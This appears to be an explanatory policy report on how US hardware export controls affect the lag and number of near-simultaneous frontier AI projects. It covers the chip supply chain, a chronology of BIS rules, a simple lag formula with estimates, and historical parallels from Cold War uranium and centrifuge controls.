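# How export controls on computing hardware affect the number and timing of frontier AI projects

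## What a frontier AI project needs and what hardware export controls restrict

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before giving a foreign party an item or access to it. Since 2019 the United States and a few allies have used export controls to keep China and some other countries from getting the most advanced computer chips, the machines that make those chips and, from November 2026, large amounts of rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US rules, which are aimed largely at artificial intelligence (AI). Training, running and improving AI models takes a great deal of computing power, usually called *compute*, so a government that can withhold the hardware might be able to slow the development of the models.

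How much export controls can delay rival projects is an open question. If an American company reaches an important capability in January 2028, the best Chinese project might not reach it until 2031. Under the same licence rules, the Chinese project might instead reach it in June 2028 and a third company in September, so that three projects get there within eight months.

A *frontier AI project* is an organisation, or a state-led group of organisations, that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The *lag* is the time between the leader reaching a capability and another project reaching it, and the same interval is the leader's *lead* over that project. Projects are *near-simultaneous* if they reach the same capability within 12 months of each other, unless the text gives another window. The effect of a control is the difference between what happened and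 the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the control. A long lag therefore does not prove that a control worked, because the Chinese project in the first version might have trailed by two years anyway.

### What goes into a frontier model

Researchers usually name three technical inputs to AI (compute, data and algorithms), all of which depend on skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), by researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, gives the standard case for treating compute differently from the other inputs. From 2010, the compute that went into notable models doubled about every six months, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, so money is also an input.

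Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The money is for chips, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supplies them with data fast enough to keep them working, buildings to put them in, and electricity. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Power was the most common bottleneck in 2024 and 2025. In 2026, according to CNAS, the bottleneck is chips, and companies cannot get as many as they want even when they have the money.

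Methods and data pass between projects through papers, released models, staff who change jobs, copying and theft. This process is called *knowledge diffusion*. One form of copying, *distillation*, trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one and needs little more than access to it. Better methods also raise *algorithmic efficiency*, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, so a project with a fixed stock of chips can keep improving its models. Sastry and colleagues recall an earlier attempt to restrict a method, when the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

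### Why chips can be controlled

Sastry and colleagues base their argument on four properties of compute. Outsiders can detect it, because a training cluster fills a large building and draws as much power as a town. Its owner can exclude others from using it, because a chip that is running one job is not free for another, whereas two people can read the same paper at once. Regulators can count it, and very few firms can make it. They rate compute "high" on all four properties, but rate algorithms "low" for detectability and excludability and "medium" for the other two.

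Chips differ so much that counting them requires a common unit. An *H100-equivalent* (H100e) count is the number of H100s that would match a set of chips in arithmetic speed. BIS uses a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs a little under 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is a little under 16,000. The November 2026 rule on rented compute has a threshold of 12 million TPP, or roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch.

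The H100e is a convenient but somewhat crude unit. Nvidia's H800, a version made for China, has slower links to neighbouring chips than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so an H100e count treats the two as equal. Memory causes a similar distortion. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured a doubling time of 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic and well over three years for memory bandwidth. A new chip is therefore worth less than its H100e number suggests on any job limited by memory bandwidth.

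The argument for control also has gaps, and Sastry and colleagues name several. A satellite can spot a data centre but can't reveal what runs inside it. Training spread over many sites, if it becomes practical, would be harder to detect. The larger gap is that the four properties let a government control who has compute, but it may still be unable to control who has the capability. How much control over compute limits capability depends on how quickly methods spread and improve. BIS also tried to control the models themselves. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put a licence requirement on the weights (the trained numerical parameters) of the most advanced unpublished models. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that BIS never enforced the rule and removed the control on weights in November 2026, which left only the controls on hardware.

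### The supply chain, link by link

BIS can restrict exports in several ways, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes for chipmaking machines in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*. It can require a licence for a particular item, for sales to a particular buyer (its Entity List names such companies), or for a particular use. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can also control goods that a foreign firm makes abroad with American technology, software or tools. Without that rule, US law would give it little control over chips made in Taiwan.

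**Design.** Nvidia designs chips but owns no factories, so it pays other companies to make them. In early 2024 it had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. AMD competes with it, and Broadcom works on Google's chips. All of them depend on design software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), identifies as the market leaders. The main control at this link is a licence requirement on finished chips above a set performance. Controls on the software have been imposed and later lifted.

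**Lithography.** Lithography machines use light to project circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer, and finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines vaporise 50,000 droplets of tin a second to make light at 13.5 nanometres, then steer it with mirrors because almost every material absorbs it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. *The Lithography Loophole* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) puts the price at $150 million to $400 million a machine and the number of parts at more than 100,000. ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion of research to bring EUV to market, according to IAPS. The Dutch government has barred EUV exports to China since 2019. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can also make fairly advanced chips, though less efficiently, and only some of these machines need an export licence. Japan has required export licences for 23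 categories of chipmaking equipment since July 2023.

**Fabrication.** TSMC, in Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. A new plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Controls at this stage are most vulnerable to front companies. Huawei, the Chinese technology firm, used design firms as intermediaries to have its Ascend AI chips made at TSMC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A January 2025 US rule requires fabricators to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise, for instance by showing that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has approved the designer.

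**Memory.** More than 20 significant companies made computer memory in the 1990s. The three main ones left are Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips and uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Since December 2024, export controls have covered HBM sales to all of China. CNAS thinks these controls are unusually easy to enforce because only a handful of companies worldwide have reason to buy HBM on its own.

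**Packaging.** Packaging joins the processor and its memory stacks on a single base. Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS. Packaging was the tightest constraint on AI chip output in 2023, but that constraint has since eased. BIS controls packaging equipment and applies the same presumption to packaging firms as to fabricators.

**Servers.** More companies compete in this market, including Dell, Supermicro and several Taiwanese manufacturers. A server that contains a restricted processor also needs an export licence.

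**Cloud rental.** Most AI developers rent their compute, and outside China they rent mainly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Remote access* means using chips in someone else's data centre, often in a third country, without importing them. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because nothing is sent to the customer (guidance quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), this meant that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that sell such companies more than the 12 million TPP.

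### The controls in order

With dates up to September 2025 mostly from the Congressional Research Service, the sequence runs as follows.

- **2019:** BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List; the Netherlands, at Washington's urging, blocks EUV sales to China.
- **May 2020:** BIS extends its reach to chips that foreign firms make for Huawei with US tools.
- **August 2022:** Washington limits sales of design software for the newest transistor type, an item from Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025).
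- **October 2022:** BIS restricts advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts for China.
- **October 2023:** BIS tightens the chip thresholds and covers Chinese-headquartered firms abroad.
- **December 2024:** BIS adds HBM and more chipmaking equipment.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and the presumption for fabricators and packagers.
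- **April 2025:** The government tells Nvidia that its H20 chip needs a licence for China.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces the end of the AI Diffusion Rule and restricts design software, a step it reverses in July.
- **August 2025:** BIS approves sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China.
- **September 2025:** BIS extends controls to affiliates of listed companies.
- **November 2025:** The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspends the affiliates rule for a year.
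- **December 2025:** President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 to China, as GPS Daily's *The US-China chip war in dates* records.
- **January 2026:** BIS moves certain chips for China, the H200 class, from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.
- **May 2026:** BIS confirms that Chinese-headquartered firms need licences wherever they operate, in guidance that Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) summarise.
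- **November 2026:** BIS restricts remote access and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Dual-use goods and four separate aims

A *dual-use* item has both commercial and military uses. AI chips are an extreme case, because the same server could train a shopping assistant one week and a model for breaking into military networks the next. Regulators can't distinguish these uses by the hardware, so the rules have to depend on the buyer, country or declared purpose. For example, BIS exempts rented compute that serves only commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show people.

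Officials have given several reasons for the controls, often in the same document. Four of them are worth separating, because a control can achieve one goal but not another.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains its aim of denying military use more fully than its other aims. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and cyber-espionage as examples of the bureau's concerns. Controls achieve this aim if they limit what the other side's armed forces can field. Restricting big clusters may do little here, because some specialised military AI needs only small amounts of compute, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. A country could fall years behind at the frontier and still have enough chips for its military.

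Export controls can slow a rival's AI without lengthening the American lead, because they can slow American projects too. The Congressional Research Service lists both slowing a rival and keeping a lead among Washington's goals, and one law-firm analysis, Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), took continued American leadership to be the main concern of the October 2023 rules. If a control delays the rival by a year, but lost sales to China reduce American chipmakers' research budgets enough to delay their own side by a year, the lead stays the same. A control can also lengthen the lead by slowing the rival and speeding up American projects at the same time. CNAS argues that in a shortage every chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies, because even the older H200 uses the same scarce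 factory capacity as newer chips. That argument is convincing while the factories are full, but it would weaken if supply caught up with demand, which TSMC's chief executive expects in 2027.

Limiting how many actors can build dangerous systems is a separate aim, closer to the control of nuclear materials. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described chip controls as possible "nonproliferation tools" well before the current rules. The AI Diffusion Rule came nearest to this aim. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reports that BIS meant the rule to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" while still letting countries that accepted security conditions buy. The measure of success is the number of projects, and export controls do not restrict domestic ones. A rule could set China back five years and still leave four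 nearly simultaneous projects in the San Francisco area. It could even increase the number of projects later, because a country that cannot buy foreign hardware has a reason to make its own (*domestic substitution*) and, if it succeeds, can supply other countries that Washington has refused.

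## How a hardware restriction can delay rivals or bring them level

A hardware restriction delays a rival by leaving it with less compute than the leader. The length of the delay depends on how fast everyone's compute grows, how fast methods improve, and how soon the rival learns of the improvements. Under some conditions, the same restriction can make several projects reach the frontier at about the same time.

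### Why capabilities spread while the biggest spenders stay ahead

Training a model to a fixed level of performance gets cheaper every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use a simple model to work out who gains from falling training costs.

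In one model of AI development, a developer spends an amount *i* on training compute. The hardware determines how many computing operations that money buys, *h*(*i*), and the algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce, *f*(*h*(*i*)). Both conversions improve over time, so the same investment yields higher performance.

The shift lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more actors can reach it (the *access effect*). It also increases the performance that a given sum of money buys (the *performance effect*). Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) described both effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, and Pilz and colleagues later applied them to compute.

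Suppose a large AI company, a smaller firm with a moderate budget and a lone hobbyist all lack some capability. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches it first, then the smaller firm, and eventually the hobbyist. By then the large company is well ahead again, because every improvement that helped the hobbyist helped it too.

This order depends on three simplifying assumptions: everyone's spending stays constant, everyone gets new methods at the same time, and nobody uses anyone else's model. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three. Large developers have raised their spending faster than others, kept methods to themselves and designed their own chips, which widens the gap. Published model weights and theft narrow it. A *performance ceiling*, a point beyond which better performance brings little benefit, also narrows it. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed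 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which the leaders could barely improve while everyone else caught up.

The model does not include export controls, but they would reduce the number of operations a dollar buys in the restricted country, either because the permitted chips are worse or because better chips must be smuggled in at a higher price. They may also limit the number of operations available at any price. The access effect would still continue, so a control would normally delay the restricted project in reaching a capability but not prevent it from doing so.

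### A formula for the lag

Pilz and colleagues draw their curves without putting months on them. A few more assumptions give a rough formula, which is only an illustration.

Suppose capability depends on nothing but *effective compute*, meaning the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. The follower has 1/R of the leader's compute. Both projects' compute grows at rate g, methods improve at rate a, and each improvement reaches the follower d years after the leader has it. At time t, the leader's effective compute is proportional to e^((g + a)t). At the later time t + lag, the follower's is proportional to (1/R) × e^(g(t + lag)) × e^(a(t + lag − d)). Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives:

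lag = (ln R + a·d) / (g + a)

The rates are continuous, so something that triples every year grows at a rate of ln 3, or about 1.1 per year. If compute and efficiency both triple every year and methods spread instantly (d = 0), a follower with a third of the leader's compute is 6 months behind. A follower with a tenth is about 12.6 months behind, and one with a thirtieth is about 18.6 months behind.

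The lead grows only with the logarithm of R, so a long lead is hard to achieve by restricting chips alone. Each doubling of R adds the same 3.8 months, whether R goes from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20. A government that has already held a rival to a tenth of the leader's compute would have to hold it to a hundredth to gain another 12.6 months.

Secrecy affects the lag through d. At these rates, keeping methods from the follower for a year adds 6 months to the lag, the same as cutting its compute to a third.

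An estimate that training compute triples each year is now too low. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same figure for the most compute-intensive models.

Tripling each year is still a reasonable middle estimate for algorithmic efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures close to it, including a guess of 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Another comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which estimates about 3× from the falling price of running open models, after dividing out the part due to cheaper hardware.

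Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that better methods make compute about 6× more effective each year. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale using results from 38 benchmarks. They then estimated how much extra compute improves capability by comparing models within Meta's Llama families, which share a training recipe but differ in size, and credited the rest of the frontier's progress to better methods. The estimate depends heavily on which Llama family they use, and the full range is 1× to 50× a year.

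The table gives the lag in months for several combinations, with d = 0. The last column gives the value of R at which the lag reaches a year, which is the product of the two annual multiples.

| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | R = 3 | R = 10 | R = 30 | R for a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 6.0 | 12.6 | 18.6 | 9 |
| 5× | 3× | 4.9 | 10.2 | 15.1 | 15 |
| 5× | 6× | 3.9 | 8.1 | 12.0 | 30 |
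| 2.5× | 3× | 6.5 | 13.7 | 20.3 | 7.5 |

Faster growth shortens the lag because the follower reaches the leader's earlier level sooner. But the leader also advances faster, so a lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in capability.

The 2.5× in the last row is Epoch AI's figure for growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. Leading developers have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects this to get harder within a few years, once their growth depends more directly on total production. Training runs have also been getting about 1.4× longer each year. At that rate they would reach about nine months around 2027, and Epoch AI estimates that longer runs are not worthwhile. The last row may therefore be the better guide to the late 2020s.

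One estimate falls far outside the table's range. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the least compute any model has needed to match a capability already reached, and estimates that this falls about 60-fold a year. Combined with 5× annual growth in compute, that rate would put even a follower at R = 30 only about 7 months behind. However, some of the decline may come from distillation, in which case the figure partly measures copying.

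### Where the assumptions fail

Equal growth is probably the weakest assumption, since a control can slow the growth of a rival's compute as well as reduce its present stock. Suppose the leader's compute grows 5× a year, the follower's grows 2.5×, and efficiency triples for both. R then doubles every year. If R starts at 10, the follower will match the leader's current capability in 13.7 months, but it will match the capability the leader reaches two years from now 22 months after the leader does. A control that keeps slowing the rival's growth therefore delays it much more than a one-time cut of the same initial size.

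Ho and colleagues estimate that a project that received no more chips would gain about 0.3 units of capability a year on their scale from better methods alone, compared with 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. The 0.3 figure is uncertain (0.1 to 0.5), and the experience of the Chinese developer DeepSeek is a better test of how far methods can replace chips.

R also has to be calculated for individual projects, but most published chip counts are for countries or owners, and much of the world's AI compute does not belong to a frontier project. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the compute that five leading developers use, which is the kind of figure the formula needs. Because R is per project, a restricted country can lower it without obtaining more chips. Four projects at R = 20 could pool their hardware and become one project at R = 5. At the original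 tripling rates, that would cut the lag from 16 months to about 9, but the country would have one project instead of four.

The formula also assumes that a new method is equally useful to everyone, which may overstate how well the follower does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that efficiency gains depend strongly on the scale of training. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but for small runs the gain could be as little as 20-fold. A follower that uses the leader's methods with less compute may therefore gain less from them. The small runs are tiny by current standards, so it is unclear how much a tenfold difference in compute would reduce the gains for a project near the frontier.

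Distillation can instead make the real lag shorter than the formula implies, because it gives the follower some of the leader's capability without the compute that produced it. Released weights can shorten the lag further, since a follower can download the model.

### Counting the projects

The individual lags determine how many projects reach a capability at nearly the same time. If compute and efficiency both triple every year, as in the earlier case, four projects with R of 1, 1.5, 2 and 6 reach a given capability at 0, 2, 4 and 10 months, so all four arrive within a year. If the last project is in a restricted country and an export control raises its R from 6 to 20, it arrives at 16 months instead, and the number arriving within a year falls from four to three.

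The other three projects are in the country that imposed the control, so it does not change them. One country could realistically have three projects this close together. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models of late 2025, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were so close in capability that their developers were probably a few months apart.

The result also depends on the growth rates. If compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 6×, a project at R = 20 is only 10.6 months behind. The control cuts the rival's compute just as much as before, but the count stays at four.

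### How projects end up level

If the leader can't add compute but the followers still can, R falls towards 1. Once every project has reached the same ceiling on compute, g is zero and the formula reduces to lag = d, the time that methods take to spread between projects. If methods spread in three months, all the projects reach a given capability within three months of each other.

A limit on electricity or a treaty on the size of training runs could bring rivals level with the leader. An export control doesn't do this by itself, because the leader can still buy chips, but it can bring the restricted projects level with one another. If a rule holds several firms to roughly the same amount of compute, they may all be a year and a half behind the leader but only weeks apart from one another.

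Some projects may know how to build a certain model and lack only the chips. While the restriction lasts, they keep improving their methods but can't use them at full scale. If the licensing policy then changes, or compute becomes cheap enough, they could all get the hardware within the same few months.

Suppose one company would have bought its cluster in 2026 and another in 2028, but an export control makes both wait until 2029. The two-year gap between them shrinks to any difference in when their clusters arrive and how long their training runs take. A government that looked only at the delay would count the control as a success and miss that it had also brought the companies level.

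**A domestic supply chain.** Domestic substitution can also bring projects level, because a chipmaker that has spent billions on factories will usually want more than one customer. For example, three restricted projects at R = 20 would each be 16 months behind. If domestic chips brought them all to R = 6, they would each be about 10 months behind. Adding the three unrestricted projects from the earlier count gives six within a year, up from four before the control.

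This depends on domestic chips being good enough and plentiful enough to matter, which is far from guaranteed. It also depends on who gets them, because a state that gave the whole supply to one national champion would create a single strong rival.

### Is the know-how already widespread?

Projects can only be waiting for hardware if they already know how to use it, and there is a fairly strong argument that many of them do.

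AI techniques tend to be simple once someone has found them, and competent engineers can often see roughly what is coming next. Some people who followed the field closely say that by 2020 or 2021 they could see much of today's approach coming. Plausible ingredients for keeping a model on track through weeks of work, for example, include summaries of earlier work, a memory the model can read and write, longer training episodes and a way to delegate subtasks. Outsiders may not know which mixture works, but they can find out by running experiments, which mostly require compute.

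If this is right, most would-be developers are behind because they lack chips, money or the intention to compete. Leaks, distillation and staff who change jobs would help them catch up sooner, but they could catch up without any of these. Compute also keeps getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023.

Secrecy is the most obvious problem for the argument. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. They also note that large training runs are difficult to engineer, so knowing such details may not get a newcomer very far. Newcomers might not get cheaper chips either, because the largest buyers could keep outbidding them if each extra chip became more valuable to those who already had the most.

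The recollections are also weak evidence, since people remember the predictions that came true. The argument seems much more convincing as a claim about companies that already train large models and trail by about a year than as a claim that practically anyone could build a frontier system.

### Whether hardware or ideas set the pace

How much a hardware restriction can achieve depends on what limits AI progress, which was already disputed in 2010. A common argument at the time was that processors as powerful as a human brain would soon be cheap, and that human-level AI would follow within a few decades. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined what would happen if the hardware arrived but the software took much longer.

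Sandberg's summary of the talk *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) compares two cases. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine anyone can afford. There will be little spare computing power for extra copies, and further progress will have to wait for more hardware. If ideas are the limit, hardware will keep improving while researchers are stuck. When someone finds the missing idea, there will be far more computing power than one such AI needs. This surplus, called a *hardware overhang*, would allow many copies to run immediately and progress to become very sudden.

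At the time, Sandberg leaned towards thinking that ideas were the bottleneck. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable improvement in machine intelligence, and 10,000 researchers working for one year probably could not match 1,000 working for ten. Progress in language models since then suggests a larger role for hardware. Ho's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that better methods had mattered less than increases in compute over the previous decade.

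Both versions have fairly clear consequences for export controls, though neither was about them. If hardware is the limit, withholding it delays a rival, roughly as the lag formula describes. If ideas are the limit, lacking the latest chips does a rival little harm until someone finds the missing idea. If the idea then leaks, anyone with a large enough stock of older chips can use it, and several projects may succeed at about the same time. If it stays secret, the leader's advantage depends more on security than on chips.

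If AI developers all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, therefore expected that sharing AI knowledge openly would put more actors near the frontier and tighten the race, which would make it harder for a leader to pause for safety work.

His argument also depends on whether the bottleneck is hardware or ideas. Computing power is fairly easy to buy, and governments can control it to some extent, so a race limited by hardware favours those who already have wealth and power. Export controls are a sensible tool in that case. If hardware is plentiful and only one insight is missing, a small group could combine that insight with widely known ideas and win, and export controls would do little to stop it.

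The disagreement is now about AI systems that do AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether these systems could make progress accelerate without additional chips or human researchers. In his model, this requires AI both to take over more research tasks and to produce more research per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If AI can do more tasks but is no more efficient, the same compute must be divided among more tasks.

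Each kind of improvement needs a return above 1, meaning that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles what it yields. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and progress accelerates in 49% of his simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress, which is *a* in the lag formula. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

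The 49% figure does not account for the possibility that AI research needs compute-heavy experiments, in which case hardware would limit its pace however many automated researchers there were. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as one of the strongest arguments against such an explosion, and Tadepalli says his model does not cover it.

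If progress accelerated in this way, the lag formula would no longer hold, because *a* would no longer be constant or the same for both sides. A leader that kept its methods private would improve faster than its followers, and more compute would let it run more automated researchers. A chip restriction that had previously delayed rivals by only a few months could then matter a great deal.

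## Earlier attempts to withhold hardware: uranium, Soviet computing and supercomputers

The United States led or joined at least five earlier attempts to keep strategic hardware from other countries. They concerned uranium ore, gas centrifuges, computers for the Soviet bloc, Cray supercomputers for India and Intel processors for China. Enough time has passed to compare the expected results with the actual ones. In each case, the length of the delay depended heavily on what the target already knew and what its own industry could make.

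### Uranium ore, 1943 to 1949

An atomic bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and reactors make plutonium out of uranium, so a country with no uranium can't build one. In 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, started a secret survey of the world's uranium deposits. The next year the United States and Britain set up a joint body to buy the ore. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), Groves wanted to control the world market as well as supply his own project. The most important wartime mine was Shinkolobwe, in the Belgian Congo. In his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *The most important source of uranium ore during the war years* (2025), Groves wrote that the Allies might not have been first to the bomb without a chance meeting in 1939 between the head of the mining company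 and an Englishman.

By the end of the war, the purchases seemed to have created a near-monopoly. Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, put the Trust countries' share of output from the countries then producing uranium at 97%. Of the large deposits of poorer ore that were ready for early development, he placed 60% of the tonnage in South Africa and 40% in Sweden, leaving none in the Soviet Union.

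Soviet scientists already knew most of the physics. The discovery of fission was published in 1939, and in August 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, a general account of how it had made the bomb. Spies supplied much of what the report left out. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy.

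Groves usually told officials that the Soviets would need fifteen to twenty years to build an atomic bomb. He based this on the ore monopoly and his low opinion of Soviet industry. According to War on the Rocks, a national-security website, a series of American industrialists testified in 1945, and each one made him more confident. He had not changed his mind by June 1948, when he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets would have needed at least a decade even with a complete set of American blueprints. One uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had taken 12,000 construction drawings, and the plans for the whole site would have weighed more than 230 tons. He thought the Soviet Union had too little precision industry and too few skilled people to use them.

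Other forecasts were shorter, though most were still too long. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) collects several from Michael Gordin's history *Red Cloud at Dawn*. Many scientists said 1952, an engineer writing in *Look* magazine said 1954, the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the mid-to-late 1950s and some people said 1970. Only the US Air Force got it right. According to the CIA, intelligence analysts with very little evidence predicted in October 1946 that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953, and barely changed that estimate over the next three years. This was a fairly easy case to forecast because, as Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* points out, only one country had both the motive and the resources.

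The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test.

The ore monopoly did hinder the Soviet project at first. In early 1945 the project didn't have enough uranium for a single reactor. Then Soviet search teams found roughly 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in defeated Germany, which project veterans later said had saved them about a year. The Red Army also occupied the ore-bearing mountains of Saxony, Czechoslovakia had an old uranium mine at Jáchymov, and Soviet geologists found more ore in Central Asia. Gordin puts 40% of the world's known reserves inside the Soviet Union, which is compatible with Groves's 97% because Groves was counting current output. Even if a buyer controls all the mines that are already open, a government that doesn't care about cost can open new ones and work ore too poor for any company to mine profitably.

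Stalin's government cared very little about the cost of its atomic bomb programme. In August 1945 Stalin put Lavrenti Beria, who had run the secret police, in charge of a committee with first claim on the country's people and materials. By about 1950 the programme employed several hundred thousand people, mostly in mining and construction, and many were prisoners.

Espionage helped the Soviets, but it can't account for most of Groves's error. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, David Holloway estimated that they could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it, which would still have been about a decade earlier than Groves forecast.

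Britain was a partner in the Trust, so it had ore, and its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, though Congress cut off most further help in 1946. Yet it tested its first bomb in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Access to ore evidently did not decide the order in which countries finished, and the scale of the effort seems to have mattered more. The monopoly may have delayed the Soviet project by a year or so at the beginning, but it is hard to argue that the delay was much longer.

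### Gas centrifuges

Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, which leaves the gas near the middle a little richer in uranium-235. Passing the gas through many centrifuges in turn enriches it further.

The first enrichment plants were so big that only a great power could build one. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to a passage by R. Scott Kemp quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). By the 1960s a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for a bomb a year would have fitted into a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. In 2014 such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million.

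Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former science adviser to the State Department, has studied how gas centrifuges spread. His chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (US Army War College, 2014) traces modern designs to a machine that Soviet scientists and captured Germans and Austrians perfected in 1953. The prisoners went home in 1956 knowing its principles, and within a year the knowledge had reached the United States, West Germany and the Netherlands. One of them, Gernot Zippe, rebuilt the machine in the United States under a government contract, and the US government published his reports between 1958 and 1960.

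In 1960 Washington tried to limit the spread of centrifuge technology by persuading every Western research programme to classify its designs. In later decades the main supplier countries also restricted exports of parts, special materials and machine tools. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned in 1960 that a centrifuge plant would need little power and would be easy to house and hard to detect. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes a contractor's study from the period that judged that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult to build".

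The published American reports on centrifuge designs had already reached too many people for classification to be effective. New centrifuge programmes began in Israel and France around 1960, China in 1961, Australia in 1965, Sweden in 1971, Italy and India in 1972, Japan in 1973 and Brazil in 1979. Kemp writes that almost all of them started from these reports. Nine countries had working centrifuge programmes within a decade of the attempt to classify the designs.

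Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, an article in the journal *International Security*, draws on the history of 20 countries that developed centrifuges. The chapter in Sokolski gives the numbers. Seventeen of the 20 started with small, simple machines that export rules do not effectively control. Fourteen reached a design good enough for weapons without foreign help. Typically, 10 to 20 engineers built a prototype in one to two years. Australia's programme began with two people and had no more than six researchers in its first three years. (The counts vary slightly. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, says 13 countries managed without help, and Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had studied 21 programmes.)

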